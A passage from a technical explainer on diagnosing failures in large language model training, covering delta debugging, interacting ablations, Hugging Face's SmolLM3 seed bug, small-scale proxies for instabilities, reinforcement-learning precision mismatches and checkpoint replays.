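3. It then keeps 1–4 in place and searches the second half. Adding 5 and 6 fails, while adding 5 alone passes, so the other necessary change is 6.

This takes seven tests. If the failure requires all eight changes, the algorithm takes 14, still fewer than two per change. The simple version assumes that adding changes to a failing program never makes it pass, that only one set of changes causes the failure, and that every mixture clearly passes or fails.

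The last assumption often fails for software, including training code. For example, a run that combines a new checkpoint format with an old loader may crash before it produces any loss. Zeller counts such tests as unresolved. His extended algorithm then tries smaller groups of changes, because a mixture close to the old version or the new one is more likely to run.

He tried this on a real failure. A new release of the debugger GDB no longer worked with his graphical front end, and 178,000 lines had changed since the last release. His tool divided them into 8,721 separate changes. Rebuilding the program took 370 seconds on average, so testing every change individually would have taken 37 days. When the tool split the changes at random, the search took 470 tests and 48 hours, and most of the first 457 tests were unresolved. Grouping changes by directory, file and shared variable names cut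 the search to 289 tests and 20 hours. The failure came from a one-line change of "arguments" to "argument list" in a message that the front end had to parse.

Delta debugging is much harder to use on training runs because each test takes so long. According to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training SmolLM3, a standard ablation with a 1-billion-parameter model takes about a day and a half on eight GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. At that rate, Zeller's 470 tests would use about 135,000 GPU-hours and, run one after another, take nearly two years. The method is therefore practical for failures that show up within minutes, such as a crash in the first step. For a slow degradation, a team first has to shorten the list of possible causes by other means.

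The method works for settings and inputs as well as code. Zeller and Hildebrandt used it in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002) to reduce a failing test case to the parts that cause the failure. *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of that work by Zeller, includes an example that resembles a training configuration. A compiler crashed on one program, but not when all 31 of its optimization options were on. It took seven tests to find one option that prevented the crash, and seven more to find another.

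Such quick searches depend on favorable conditions. If one item is responsible and every test that includes it fails, this algorithm needs at most 2 · log₂ n tests for n items, or 9 for 31 options. In the worst case it needs n² + 3n, or 1,054. Even after that many tests, it guarantees only that removing any single remaining item makes the failure disappear. Removing two at once might leave a smaller set that still fails.

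Zeller also found that reducing a test case can change which failure it triggers. When his tool accepted any crash of a text formatter, it cut the input down to a few characters, but these crashed the program in a different place. More than 50 characters remained when the tool required the crash to occur at the original location. "The loss became NaN" would be a similarly loose criterion for a training run.

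### Two changes that interact

An example with two changes, X and Y, shows how one-at-a-time ablation can go wrong. The losses are invented, and noise is left aside.

| Change X | Change Y | Loss if only the combination does harm | Loss if either change does all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| yes | no | 2.30 | 2.36 |
| no | yes | 2.30 | 2.36 |
| yes | yes | 2.36 | 2.36 |

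The third column could describe a fine-tuning job in which X lowers the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and Y stores the weights in bf16 instead of 32-bit. For a weight of 0.02, bf16 rounds away any update smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Updates are lost only when both changes are made, because the old learning rate gives updates large enough to change a bf16 weight, and 32-bit weights can hold the smaller updates from the new one.

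If a team adds X and Y separately to the old recipe, it sees no harm from either and rules out both. If it instead starts from the new recipe and reverts X, the learning rate change, the loss returns to 2.30, so the team may well stop there and blame X alone. If it goes on to test reverting Y instead, Y also appears to explain the whole gap, and the two apparent effects add up to 0.12 when the gap is only 0.06.

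In the last column, each change is enough to cause the failure by itself, as when two edits each switch off data shuffling. If the team reverts only one of them in the new recipe, the failure remains, so testing each this way leads the team to wrongly rule out both.

A factorial design avoids these errors by running every combination of changes. The interaction is the effect of X with Y present minus its effect with Y absent. It is 0.06 in the third column, −0.06 in the last, and 0 if the effects add up. For two changes this takes no extra compute, because the original two runs and the two reverts already make up the full design, and the team only has to look at all four results together. For ten changes, the original two runs and the ten reverts cover only 12 of the 1,024 combinations. Running all 1,024 as standard 1-billion-parameter ablations would take about 295,000 GPU-hours, more than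 the 276,480 that Hugging Face used for SmolLM3's main run.

Fractional factorial designs run only a chosen part of the combinations, so they cannot detect some interactions. The three simultaneous runs described above for eight edits have a similar limitation. If edits 1 and 2 do harm only together, all three runs pass because none contains both, and the pattern wrongly points to edit 0. One further run with edit 0 reverted would expose the mistake.

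Hugging Face's team took a middle course, testing each promising change against the current baseline and adopting it if it helped. The team then tested the next change against the new baseline. This catches a bad interaction between a new change and an adopted one. In the third column, for example, the team would adopt X and then see the loss rise when it added Y. According to the guide, components often interact, and nobody has the compute to test every combination.

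### The restart of SmolLM3

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens using 384 GPUs, after more than 100 ablations. The smaller problem that the team solved first gives a good example of a test that takes few resources and distinguishes well between possible causes.

Within hours of the launch, the number of tokens processed per second fell sharply, which had not happened in any ablation. The team listed three differences from the ablations: a larger dataset, more planned steps, and possibly the condition of the hardware. The monitoring data linked the largest drop to slow disk reads, so the engineers moved the data to local disks, but individual drops continued and became sharper. They then ran the job on a single node, at 1/48 of the size, and saw the same drops on every node they tried, which ruled out faulty hardware. The remaining difference was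 the number of planned steps, and the drops shrank when they cut it from about 3 million to 32,000. The program that feeds data to the model was building an index that grew with the number of steps.

The engineers replaced the data loader with an older one, and the training speed recovered, but the loss curve became noisier. The older loader read long documents in order, so a single poor file could fill a whole batch. The engineers reshuffled the data and launched the run again.

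This time the run looked healthy for two days. At around 1 trillion tokens, the team compared its checkpoints with those of SmolLM2, an earlier 1.7-billion-parameter model, at the same point in training. The new model was worse, although it was larger and had better data. Its loss was still falling and its benchmark scores were still rising, but more slowly than they should have. Without the saved SmolLM2 checkpoints, the team would have had little reason to worry.

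SmolLM3 added masking between documents and changed SmolLM2's form of attention, treatment of word positions, tokenizer and data mixture. The team had tested all of these changes in ablations on the 3B model, so it turned to the training framework, where a few differences remained untested. The most obvious was tensor parallelism. SmolLM2 had fit on one GPU, but the team split SmolLM3 across two because, as one of Hugging Face's developers explained to a reader, it would not fit on one without other memory-saving techniques.

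To test this suspicion, the engineers trained two 1.7B models, roughly half SmolLM3's size but with the same architecture, data and settings. Only one used tensor parallelism, and it had consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. Either run alone would have been hard to interpret, because no earlier 1.7B model had used the new recipe.

The engineers then compared the weights of the two runs and found the fault. Each GPU fills its part of a matrix with random numbers at the start, and the program had given both GPUs the same random seed, so the two parts began with correlated weights. They fixed it by adding each GPU's rank to the seed.

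If the two halves start out exactly equal, half of the units in a layer are copies of the other half. The copies receive the same inputs and gradients, so the optimizer updates them identically and they remain copies. The layer can then do no more than a layer half as wide. Hugging Face describes the weights only as correlated, but near-duplication would explain why a 3B model performed about as well as a 1.7B one.

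With the new seeds, the runs with and without tensor parallelism matched in both loss and benchmark scores. The old seeds had reproduced the problem at a second model size, and the new ones removed it, so the evidence meets both conditions for a root cause. The team also trained a 3B model with the SmolLM2 recipe. As expected, it beat the 1.7B SmolLM2 and lost to the corrected SmolLM3.

The team restarted from step 0 because the fault was in the starting weights and every checkpoint had inherited it. The model was leveling off at about the same points as SmolLM2, so finishing the run would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 with almost twice the training compute. The reset and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, which corresponds to three days on 384 GPUs plus four days on 192. If the three days were the abandoned run, the restart discarded about 27,600 GPU-hours, a tenth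 of what the main run used.

More than 100 ablations had missed the fault because none compared a run that used tensor parallelism with one that didn't. The 3B ablations all used it, so both runs in every comparison had the same bad seeds and the damage largely canceled out. The standard 1B configuration did not use it and never reached the faulty code. The team had not thought of testing tensor parallelism because the 3B results made sense. But an ablation tests only what differs between its two runs, so those results could not show whether a component shared by both runs worked.

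Hugging Face credits the ablations with the quick diagnosis, since they left tensor parallelism as the only plausible cause, and the team fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap. The ablations were a good reason to check tensor parallelism first, but they were weaker evidence than they seemed because the 3B ablations had also run with the bug. A change that made no difference in a model with half-redundant layers might make one in a healthy model. The later comparison at 3B supports the new architecture and data together, not each change separately.

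Two standard 1B ablations, one with tensor parallelism and one without, would have tested it directly before the launch. They would have taken about 576 GPU-hours, or about 1% of what the reset and debugging used. This test was an easy choice once the gap at 1 trillion tokens had appeared, but it is less clear that anyone would have chosen it before the launch from all the others available.

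## Reproducing a large-scale failure in a small model

Hugging Face could study SmolLM3's fault in a model half the size because a repeated random seed does damage at any size. Other failures are harder to reproduce in a small model. A large run may diverge while a small one with the same settings trains normally, and ablations on the small model then don't explain the divergence. Engineers first have to make the small model fail, then check that it fails for the same reason as the large one.

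### Raising the learning rate

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) at Google DeepMind. By raising the learning rate, they reproduced two instabilities that other teams had reported at much larger scale.

One of them begins in attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on other tokens. Each token has a query vector q and a key vector k, which the model computes with learned weights. The attention logit

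z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

scores how relevant token j is to token i, where d is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which gives weights that add up to 1. Because of the exponential, a lead of 10 makes one weight about 22,000 times as large as another. Once the logits reach the thousands, a token may draw on practically one other token, and training tends to fail.

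The logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not better aligned. Doubling the length of both quadruples the logit. A team training a vision model with 22 billion parameters had already addressed this problem with query-key normalization, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before they are multiplied. With 64 entries per vector, this limits the logits to 8, apart from a learned scale factor.

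The other instability affects the output logits y, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model turns them into probabilities by

p_i = e^(y_i) / Z, with Z = Σ e^(y_j)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss cannot stop the logits from drifting up or down together. In the failing runs they became very negative towards the end of training. Rounding may cause some of the harm, since bf16 can represent numbers between 256 and 512 only in steps of 2. The fix, called z-loss, adds 10⁻⁴ · (log Z)² to the loss, which pulls log Z towards zero. Weight decay also helped in the larger models.

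Both fixes worked in the small models as they had in the large ones. Without query-key normalization, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, so a rate that is safe for a small model can make a large one diverge. The method works because raising the learning rate enough makes the small model diverge too.

To compare models, Wortsman and colleagues defined learning-rate sensitivity as the average of

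min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*

over seven learning rates η from 0.0003 to 0.3. Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ* is the best loss at any of the seven rates. Suppose a model starts at 10.4, five rates give 3.3, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, and the two highest diverge. The sensitivity is then (0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 + 7.4 + 7.4)/7, or about 2.2. If a fix lowers the last two losses to 3.3 and 3.5, it drops to about 0.19.

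A sweep like this is practical only in small models. The standard run covered about 13 billion tokens. At the speed assumed earlier, 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, such a run takes about 0.7 GPU-hours for a model with 10 million parameters and about 350 GPU-hours for one with 4.8 billion. Testing all seven rates on the smaller model takes about 5 GPU-hours.

### Predicting a failure before it happens

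Wortsman and colleagues also used the small runs to predict a failure in a larger one. They recorded the largest attention logit at step 2,000 of 100,000 and noticed that every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve of this maximum against model size. The curve for a rate of 0.01 implied that the maximum would exceed 10,000 at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters, without query-key normalization. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value. Step 2,000 is 2% of the way through the run, or about 7 GPU-hours at this size.

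High learning rates could have been doing the damage in some other way, with large logits only a side effect. To test this, the team forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter model to chosen sizes and found that large logits are harmful in themselves. The loss got worse at logits of around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

Shrinking gradients were a warning sign of a different problem. Their typical size fell as models and learning rates grew, until it approached 10⁻⁸, the default value of ε in AdamW. When a gradient is the same size as ε, the update is about half its intended size, and when the gradient is a tenth of ε, the update is about 9% of its intended size. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the loss diverge. The problem would be easy to miss because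 it barely affects small models, which would train well with the default setting.

The evidence is limited because only one large run confirmed the prediction about logits, and the ε experiment used a learning rate of 0.3. The work also covers slow divergence, not sudden loss spikes.

### A number format that failed mainly in larger runs

Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, began with a failure that appeared as their own training runs got larger. Microscaling formats, which NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support, store each number in as few as 6 or 8 bits and use one shared scale for every block of 32 numbers. They trained nearly 1,000 language models with about 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using 2 × 10¹⁷ to 4.8 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP) per model. At the assumed speed, the smallest run takes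 11 minutes on one GPU and the largest about 44 GPU-hours, excluding the overhead of emulating the formats in software.

The bf16 runs converged, but some runs in the microscaling formats diverged and never recovered, mainly those of larger models that trained for longer. This is a well-documented case of small runs looking healthy while large ones fail. A team that had tested these formats only on smaller, shorter runs would probably have adopted them.

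A simpler proxy replaces the language model with a stack of basic layers that has no attention and processes no text. A fixed "teacher" network computes targets for random inputs, and a "student" network learns to match them. Each student is trained twice with the same starting weights and batches, once in 32-bit precision and once in a microscaling format.

The team had to choose the learning rate carefully. At 10⁻⁴ or below, every format was stable. At 10⁻³, even some 32-bit runs failed, so precision could not be the only cause, and a rate that high would have hidden the effect they were looking for. They used 5 × 10⁻⁴, where two of the 32-bit runs and six of the 8-bit runs were unstable.

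Their explanation is that rounding biases the gradient. They write the low-precision gradient as (1 + ζ) times the exact one, where ζ is a matrix of relative errors, and derive a rough condition for stability:

|1 − ηλ| + η‖ζ‖λ ≲ 1

Here λ is the largest curvature of the loss and ‖ζ‖ is the largest factor by which ζ can stretch a vector. Training tolerates an error of up to 1 at ηλ = 0.5, but only up to 1/3 at ηλ = 1.5. In the proxy, the estimated error first fell, then rose, and the loss diverged when it reached about 2. That estimate probably includes more than rounding error, because the exact gradients came from the separate 32-bit run. Once the weights of the two runs drifted apart, their gradients would have differed anyway.

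The researchers traced much of the bias to layer normalization, which standardizes a layer's inputs and multiplies them by learned parameters close to 1. In one 8-bit format the largest number is 448, and the common scale of a block is

X = 2^(⌊log₂ max⌋ − 8)

For a block of parameters between 0.884 and 0.904, X is 1/512. (The paper prints 1/256, but its formula gives 1/512.) Dividing by X gives values from about 452 to 463, all above 448, so the format stores them all as 448. Converted back, they all become 0.875, which erases the differences between the parameters and shrinks each by up to 3%.

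This mechanism is real but unlikely to be the whole cause. In a proxy run that diverged at around step 5,090, leaving the layer-norm parameters unrounded from step 4,500 delayed the failure without preventing it. Raising the common exponent by one, which should avoid the overflow, did not help. Switching everything to 32-bit at step 4,500 prevented the failure, as did rounding only in the forward pass from that step. At step 5,080 the same two changes only delayed it, so an engineer who tested a correct fix from that point might well have rejected it.

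The proxy was most useful for choosing fixes. Keeping activations and layer norms in bf16, or rounding only in the forward pass, cut the number of diverging proxy runs from six to two. Both changes then stabilized the language models in all the 8-bit formats. Models of 160 to 540 million parameters with weights in one of those formats and activations in bf16 had a validation loss within 0.002 of that from full bf16 training. Because the first change keeps both activations and layer norms in bf16, its success does not show which of them mattered more.

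### Failures after tool calls

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own training text. It answers a question, a program scores the answer, and an update makes the tokens of higher-scoring answers more likely. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes long runs in which agents also called external tools. Loss, reward and other averages stayed steady for a long time before the runs became unstable.

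The explanation involves r, the probability that the current model gives a token divided by the probability that a reference model gives it. The update weights each token by r, so the update's variance grows with the average of r². Text after a tool call is often unlike anything the reference model would produce, which makes the denominator small and r large.

A made-up example shows why averages conceal this. Suppose 10% of tokens come after a tool call, a tenth of those have a ratio r of 20, and all other tokens have a ratio of 1. The average of |log r| is only 0.03, but the average of r² is about 5, compared with 1 if every token had a ratio of 1. The 95th percentile of |log r| is 0 over all tokens but 3.0 over the tokens after tool calls. Microsoft therefore monitors this percentile separately for text before and after tool calls.

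Its engineers reproduced the pattern with an open-weight model in a small tool-using loop. Large ratios became more common after tool calls while the averages stayed steady, and restricting what the tools could return suppressed this increase. The experiment reproduced the warning sign but not a collapse, and the engineers describe the runs as short and not designed for statistical power. The experiment is decent evidence that tool calls produce extreme ratios, but much weaker evidence that these ratios caused the production failures.

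### Precision, kernels or routing

A dispute over another reinforcement-learning failure shows how several small-scale experiments can each seem to find the root cause. To save time, most systems generate answers with an inference engine and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Both engines use the same weights, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training engine therefore learns from answers sampled from a slightly different distribution than the one it computes.

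Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to bf16. The next number after 1 that bf16 can represent is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in fp16, an older 16-bit format. fp16 has a much narrower range, but this matters less once pre-training has settled the size of the model's numbers. Switching to fp16 reduced the mismatch over whole answers by a factor of about 24.

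"Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16" describes a well-designed small-scale test. The researchers had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each problem in a mathematics dataset 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. The model can already solve each of these problems some of the time, so a sound training method should teach it to solve nearly all of them, and a method that stays below about 95% is suspect. On eight GPUs with the bf16 number format, the common algorithm GRPO peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another before collapsing. With the fp16 format, a basic algorithm reached 99%. Fp16 also improved training for models with 14 and 30 billion parameters.

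*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) emphasizes kernels. Its reference is VeXact, an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit by using the same kernels and always adding numbers in the same order. In a 30-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, the run with the ordinary engine began to deteriorate after step 280, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753. Experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusion for three random seeds.

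These findings conflict less than they seem to, because rounding causes a mismatch only if the two engines round differently, and different kernels do little harm if the rounding is fine enough. As in the earlier case, the two changes do damage only in combination. Each team removed one of them and saw the failure disappear, which was good evidence for its own fix but didn't rule out the other explanation. This assumes that the VeXact runs used bf16, as the paper's example of the mismatch does. Switching to fp16 is the easier fix because it takes only a few lines of code and does not slow generation.

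Routing matters only in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that such a switch can cut a probability from 0.9 to about 0.001.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-odds that the generation and training engines gave the same tokens. In a dense model, one without experts, the differences were about as small as bf16 rounding would produce. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were enormous, and these became more common when the engines chose different experts in more layers. Routing thus amplifies the rounding differences, and a small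 dense model cannot reproduce this effect because it has no routing. One remedy, summarized in *FP8-RL* (2026), is to record the experts chosen during generation and use the same ones in training.

### Is it the same failure?

A small model is a convincing proxy if it shows the same symptom as the large run, the same intermediate signals beforehand, and the same response to a fix. The symptom alone is weak evidence. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents a two-parameter model whose loss rises tenfold within two steps and then settles. The learning rate is too high for the curvature at the starting point, and the jump carries the model to a flatter region. The result looks like a loss spike, but whether spikes in large pre-training runs arise this way is an open question.

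Raising the learning rate makes a loss spike easier to reproduce in a small model, but the spike becomes less reliable evidence of what caused the original failure. In the 1.4-billion-parameter runs in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), the learning rate determined which type of instability appeared. A small model trained at a very high rate may therefore spike for a different reason than the large model did.

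Intermediate signals help if engineers compare how they change over time, because absolute levels can mislead. According to *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already has attention logits of about 4,800, well above the level that damaged the 10-million-parameter model at DeepMind. Growth would have been the warning sign, but the maximum stayed within 1% of its original value during fine-tuning, and nothing suggested a problem.

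The choice of signal matters too. The gradient norm rose gradually before the microscaling failures, but it gave little warning of loss spikes in the pre-training runs of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of models of different sizes. If the gradient norm climbs steadily in the proxy but not in the large run, the two failures probably have different causes. For 700 steps of one of the 1.7-billion-parameter runs without VeXact, a standard measure of how far each update moves the model stayed close to its value in the healthy run, even as the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40.

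Checking how the model responds to a fix is the strongest of these tests, provided the fix acts on the suspected cause, since some changes only suppress the symptom. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* reports that skipping a small fraction of high-loss tokens eliminated the spikes in a model with 162 million parameters but made it converge to a worse loss.

*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) compares fixes applied at the same step to a model whose attention was collapsing in low precision. Limiting the queries and keys rescued both runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Changing how the softmax handles its largest input rescued neither, and those runs ended at 6.45 and 8.07. Capping the softmax inputs worked only when the cap also reduced the gradient flowing back to the queries and keys. These results point quite specifically to that gradient, though with only two seeds. A useful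 proxy should reproduce which fixes fail as well as which succeed.

By these standards, the attention-logit proxy is very good, because divergence, logit growth and the effect of normalization all match at both scales. The student–teacher network is nearly as good. However, clamping was less uniform in the language models than in this network, so the network is less certain evidence for the cause of the failure than for which fixes to use.

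### What small models miss

Engineers who shrink a model by removing layers may also remove the failure they want to study. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports loss spikes in the training of MIST, a family of chemistry models, on a large dataset. The spikes never occurred in models with fewer than 10 layers, and they seemed to become more likely as layers were added. Affected runs continued but failed to converge. The remedies were to move layer normalization to the start of each block and to make the optimizer's average of squared gradients adapt faster. Experiments on a shallow model could not have identified these remedies, because the model had no spikes to remove. Depth also mattered at DeepMind, where adding layers increased learning-rate sensitivity faster than widening them did. A narrow model with the original number of layers is therefore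 probably a safer proxy than a wide, shallow one.

A small job also uses fewer ranks, which can hide faults. SmolLM3's standard 1B ablations ran without tensor parallelism, so they never used the bad seeds. Short sequences hide other faults, such as the memory error in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In reinforcement learning, the mismatch between the training and inference engines also builds up from token to token, so a proxy that writes short answers will understate it.

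Using fewer experts in the small model also removes a possible source of failure. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that in a large mixture-of-experts model, some experts could stop working while the router's statistics still looked healthy. In other cases, activations exploded in only a few experts. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) found that noise in the training text made larger models diverge more often, and that two of four runs differing only in their random seed diverged. A single small run that trains normally is therefore poor evidence that the data are safe.

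A mid-sized model can be a reasonable compromise. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, using an optimizer called Muon. According to its announcement, exploding attention logits became a persistent problem as the team scaled up from an earlier model. The technical report shows the same problem in a model with 53 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the final size, whose largest logit soon passed 1,000. The smaller model therefore worked as a proxy for the larger one.

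K2's form of attention does not store complete keys when the model is in use, which ruled out query-key normalization, so the team limited each attention head separately. Whenever a head's largest logit S exceeds 100, the optimizer multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(100/S). At S = 400 this halves both, which brings the logit back to 100. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its logits reached the limit early and began to decline after about 30% of the steps. A smooth run does not prove that K2 needed the limit, but repeating the run without it would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours at the assumed speed, so the mid-sized run is about as much evidence as one could reasonably expect.

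Late failures are the hardest to reproduce. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an unrelated model, reports a severe loss spike at around step 464,000, whereas DeepMind's standard runs lasted only 100,000 steps. Raising the learning rate may make a failure happen sooner, but it may also produce a different one. If no smaller model shows the failure in a reasonable time, engineers have to replay the large run from a checkpoint early enough for a fix to work.

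## Rerunning the full-scale job with one change

To replay part of a large run, engineers load a checkpoint from before the failure and continue training from it twice. One copy runs without the suspected cause, and the other, the control, repeats the original settings. If only the control fails, the suspected cause is probably the real one, provided nothing else differed between the copies. This avoids the question of whether a small model fails for the same reason as the large one. But each copy uses as much compute per day as the original run, so the method makes sense only when no smaller experiment can identify the cause.

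The replay has to start from a checkpoint that still exists. *K2-Horizon* saved one about every 250 steps while training its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, but later deleted most of them, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps. At the speed assumed earlier, one step takes about 4.4 GPU-hours. Getting from the nearest earlier checkpoint to the step of interest therefore takes at most 1,100 GPU-hours for a recent failure, but up to 22,000 for one discovered much later.

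### The PaLM replay

The best-known replay was done on PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch size and parallelism during training, reports that PaLM's loss spiked roughly 20 times. The team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, including those from just before and during the spike, and it did not recur. The team then trained on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint and again saw no spike.

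| Starting checkpoint | Batches around the spike | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 steps before the spike | Included | Spike |
| About 100 steps before the spike | Skipped | No spike |
| A different one | Included | No spike |

The third row rules out the simplest explanation, a corrupt file or strange document that would cause a spike in any model. The second row suggests that the model's state was not enough by itself either. The spike apparently required both that data and that state.

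This leaves open what was wrong with the state, which could have been the weights or either of the optimizer's running averages. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists several proposed causes of such spikes, including attention that concentrates on too few tokens and the behavior of the Adam optimizer at large scale. It is also unclear whether the skipped batches were special. Skipping them changed the state in which the model trained on all later data, and that alone may have prevented the spike. Skipping 300 unremarkable batches instead would have tested this. The PaLM team never found the root cause, according to the engineering guide *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*.

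Later work suggests that data can trigger a spike without being the whole cause. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on an open language model, links many spikes to documents that repeat the same few words at length. The same repeated text could cause a spike in one data order but not after a reshuffle, and masking such text reduced the spikes without eliminating them. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* tried skipping every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restoring an earlier optimizer state each time, but this only delayed the spikes.

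The K2-Horizon run includes something close to a repeat of Google's experiment. At around step 199,555, its loss rose from 0.9 to 18, and training restarted from step 199,500. Of ten attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without a spike. Four later resumes at step 199,500 also passed it without a spike.

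If the batches were the same throughout, the problem was already present in the first checkpoint at step 199,500, and small numerical differences over the 3,500 replayed steps were enough to avoid it. A fix tested from step 196,000 would probably have looked successful even if it did nothing. New spikes soon appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520.

### What has to stay the same

Both arms need the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. If the averages are missing, AdamW restarts them, and its correction for early steps makes the first update move almost every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient. When the K2-Horizon team deliberately discarded the optimizer state between two phases of pre-training, it gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. An arm that resets the optimizer therefore tests the reset along with the intended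 change.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training steps anyone can reproduce exactly. The paper points out that with an ordinary data loader, changing the number of parallel workers changes the batches. Its loader instead computes a single sequence of text windows from the random seed and the list of files, then distributes the windows among the ranks. To resume, the loader needs the number of documents taken from each source, the state of its random number generator and the partly filled window in its buffer.

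Random numbers used elsewhere in training cause the same problem, because a GPU's generator can produce different numbers when the work is split differently. Donaghy and colleagues compute each number directly from the seed and the number's position, so it stays the same however the work is split.

Sometimes a change of hardware forces a change in the training recipe. Marin, an open-source project, began training a 32-billion-parameter model on four groups of Google's TPU chips, with 8,192 sequences per batch. When it moved to three groups, it cut the batch to 7,680 because 8,192 is not divisible by 3. A rerun on the new machines would have had a different batch size from the original run. Splitting the same calculation across a different number of chips can also change the result slightly. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*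 (2025) identifies this as one of the main remaining obstacles to exact repeatability in inference.

Even on the same machines, two runs can differ because computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and many kernels add them in whatever order they arrive. Across ten identical backward passes, *DASH* (2026) measured gradient differences of around 0.0001 with such kernels and none with kernels that add in a fixed order.

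Small differences like these can grow during training. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which trains small models with one-bit weights, reports that repeats with the same seed differed in loss by up to about 0.02. That is as large as the gap between the two runs in the first example (2.30 and 2.32). Rounding could even determine whether some of the paper's runs stalled.

### What exact repeatability costs

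A deterministic program gives the same bits every time on the same machines. Bitwise reproducibility, as Donaghy and colleagues use the term, also requires the same bits on different hardware. A replay on the original cluster needs only determinism, which can take much less compute.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes deterministic kernels for all of training. In the backward pass of attention, for example, each part of the GPU adds up its own results, and the program then combines these sums in a fixed order. DeepSeek says the overhead is minimal and that determinism makes it easier to find the numerical causes of loss spikes. Open-1B's stricter guarantee came with far more overhead. On 48 GPUs, its training code was about five times slower than ordinary PyTorch, partly because its developers had not optimized it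 as well.

Determinism can halve the compute for a replay, because if a control arm would repeat the original run bit for bit, the original run can serve as the control. Engineers can check that training repeats exactly by rerunning a few steps. Open-1B's developers trained it in seven segments and, after each restart, compared fingerprints of the repeated steps with those from the previous segment.

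This doesn't solve the problem seen in K2-Horizon, however. A deterministic control always fails at the same step, but any change to the other run slightly alters its training path, and that alone may make the failure disappear.

### When the hardware is the difference

The arms can also differ because one includes a faulty chip. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

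In one experiment, the researchers copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step so that errors couldn't accumulate, then measured how far each step's gradient was from the correct one. The largest relative error was 5.1% on the worst machine and practically zero on the best. When they let errors accumulate during pre-training, the loss stayed similar to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted away from its weights. Some machines also produced loss spikes during fine-tuning, and in some cases these ruined the weights completely.

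The errors often came in bursts, with long periods of correct results between them. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in a test of individual attention and feed-forward blocks. A replay without errors therefore does not rule out a faulty machine, as ByteDance's ten reruns from one checkpoint showed.

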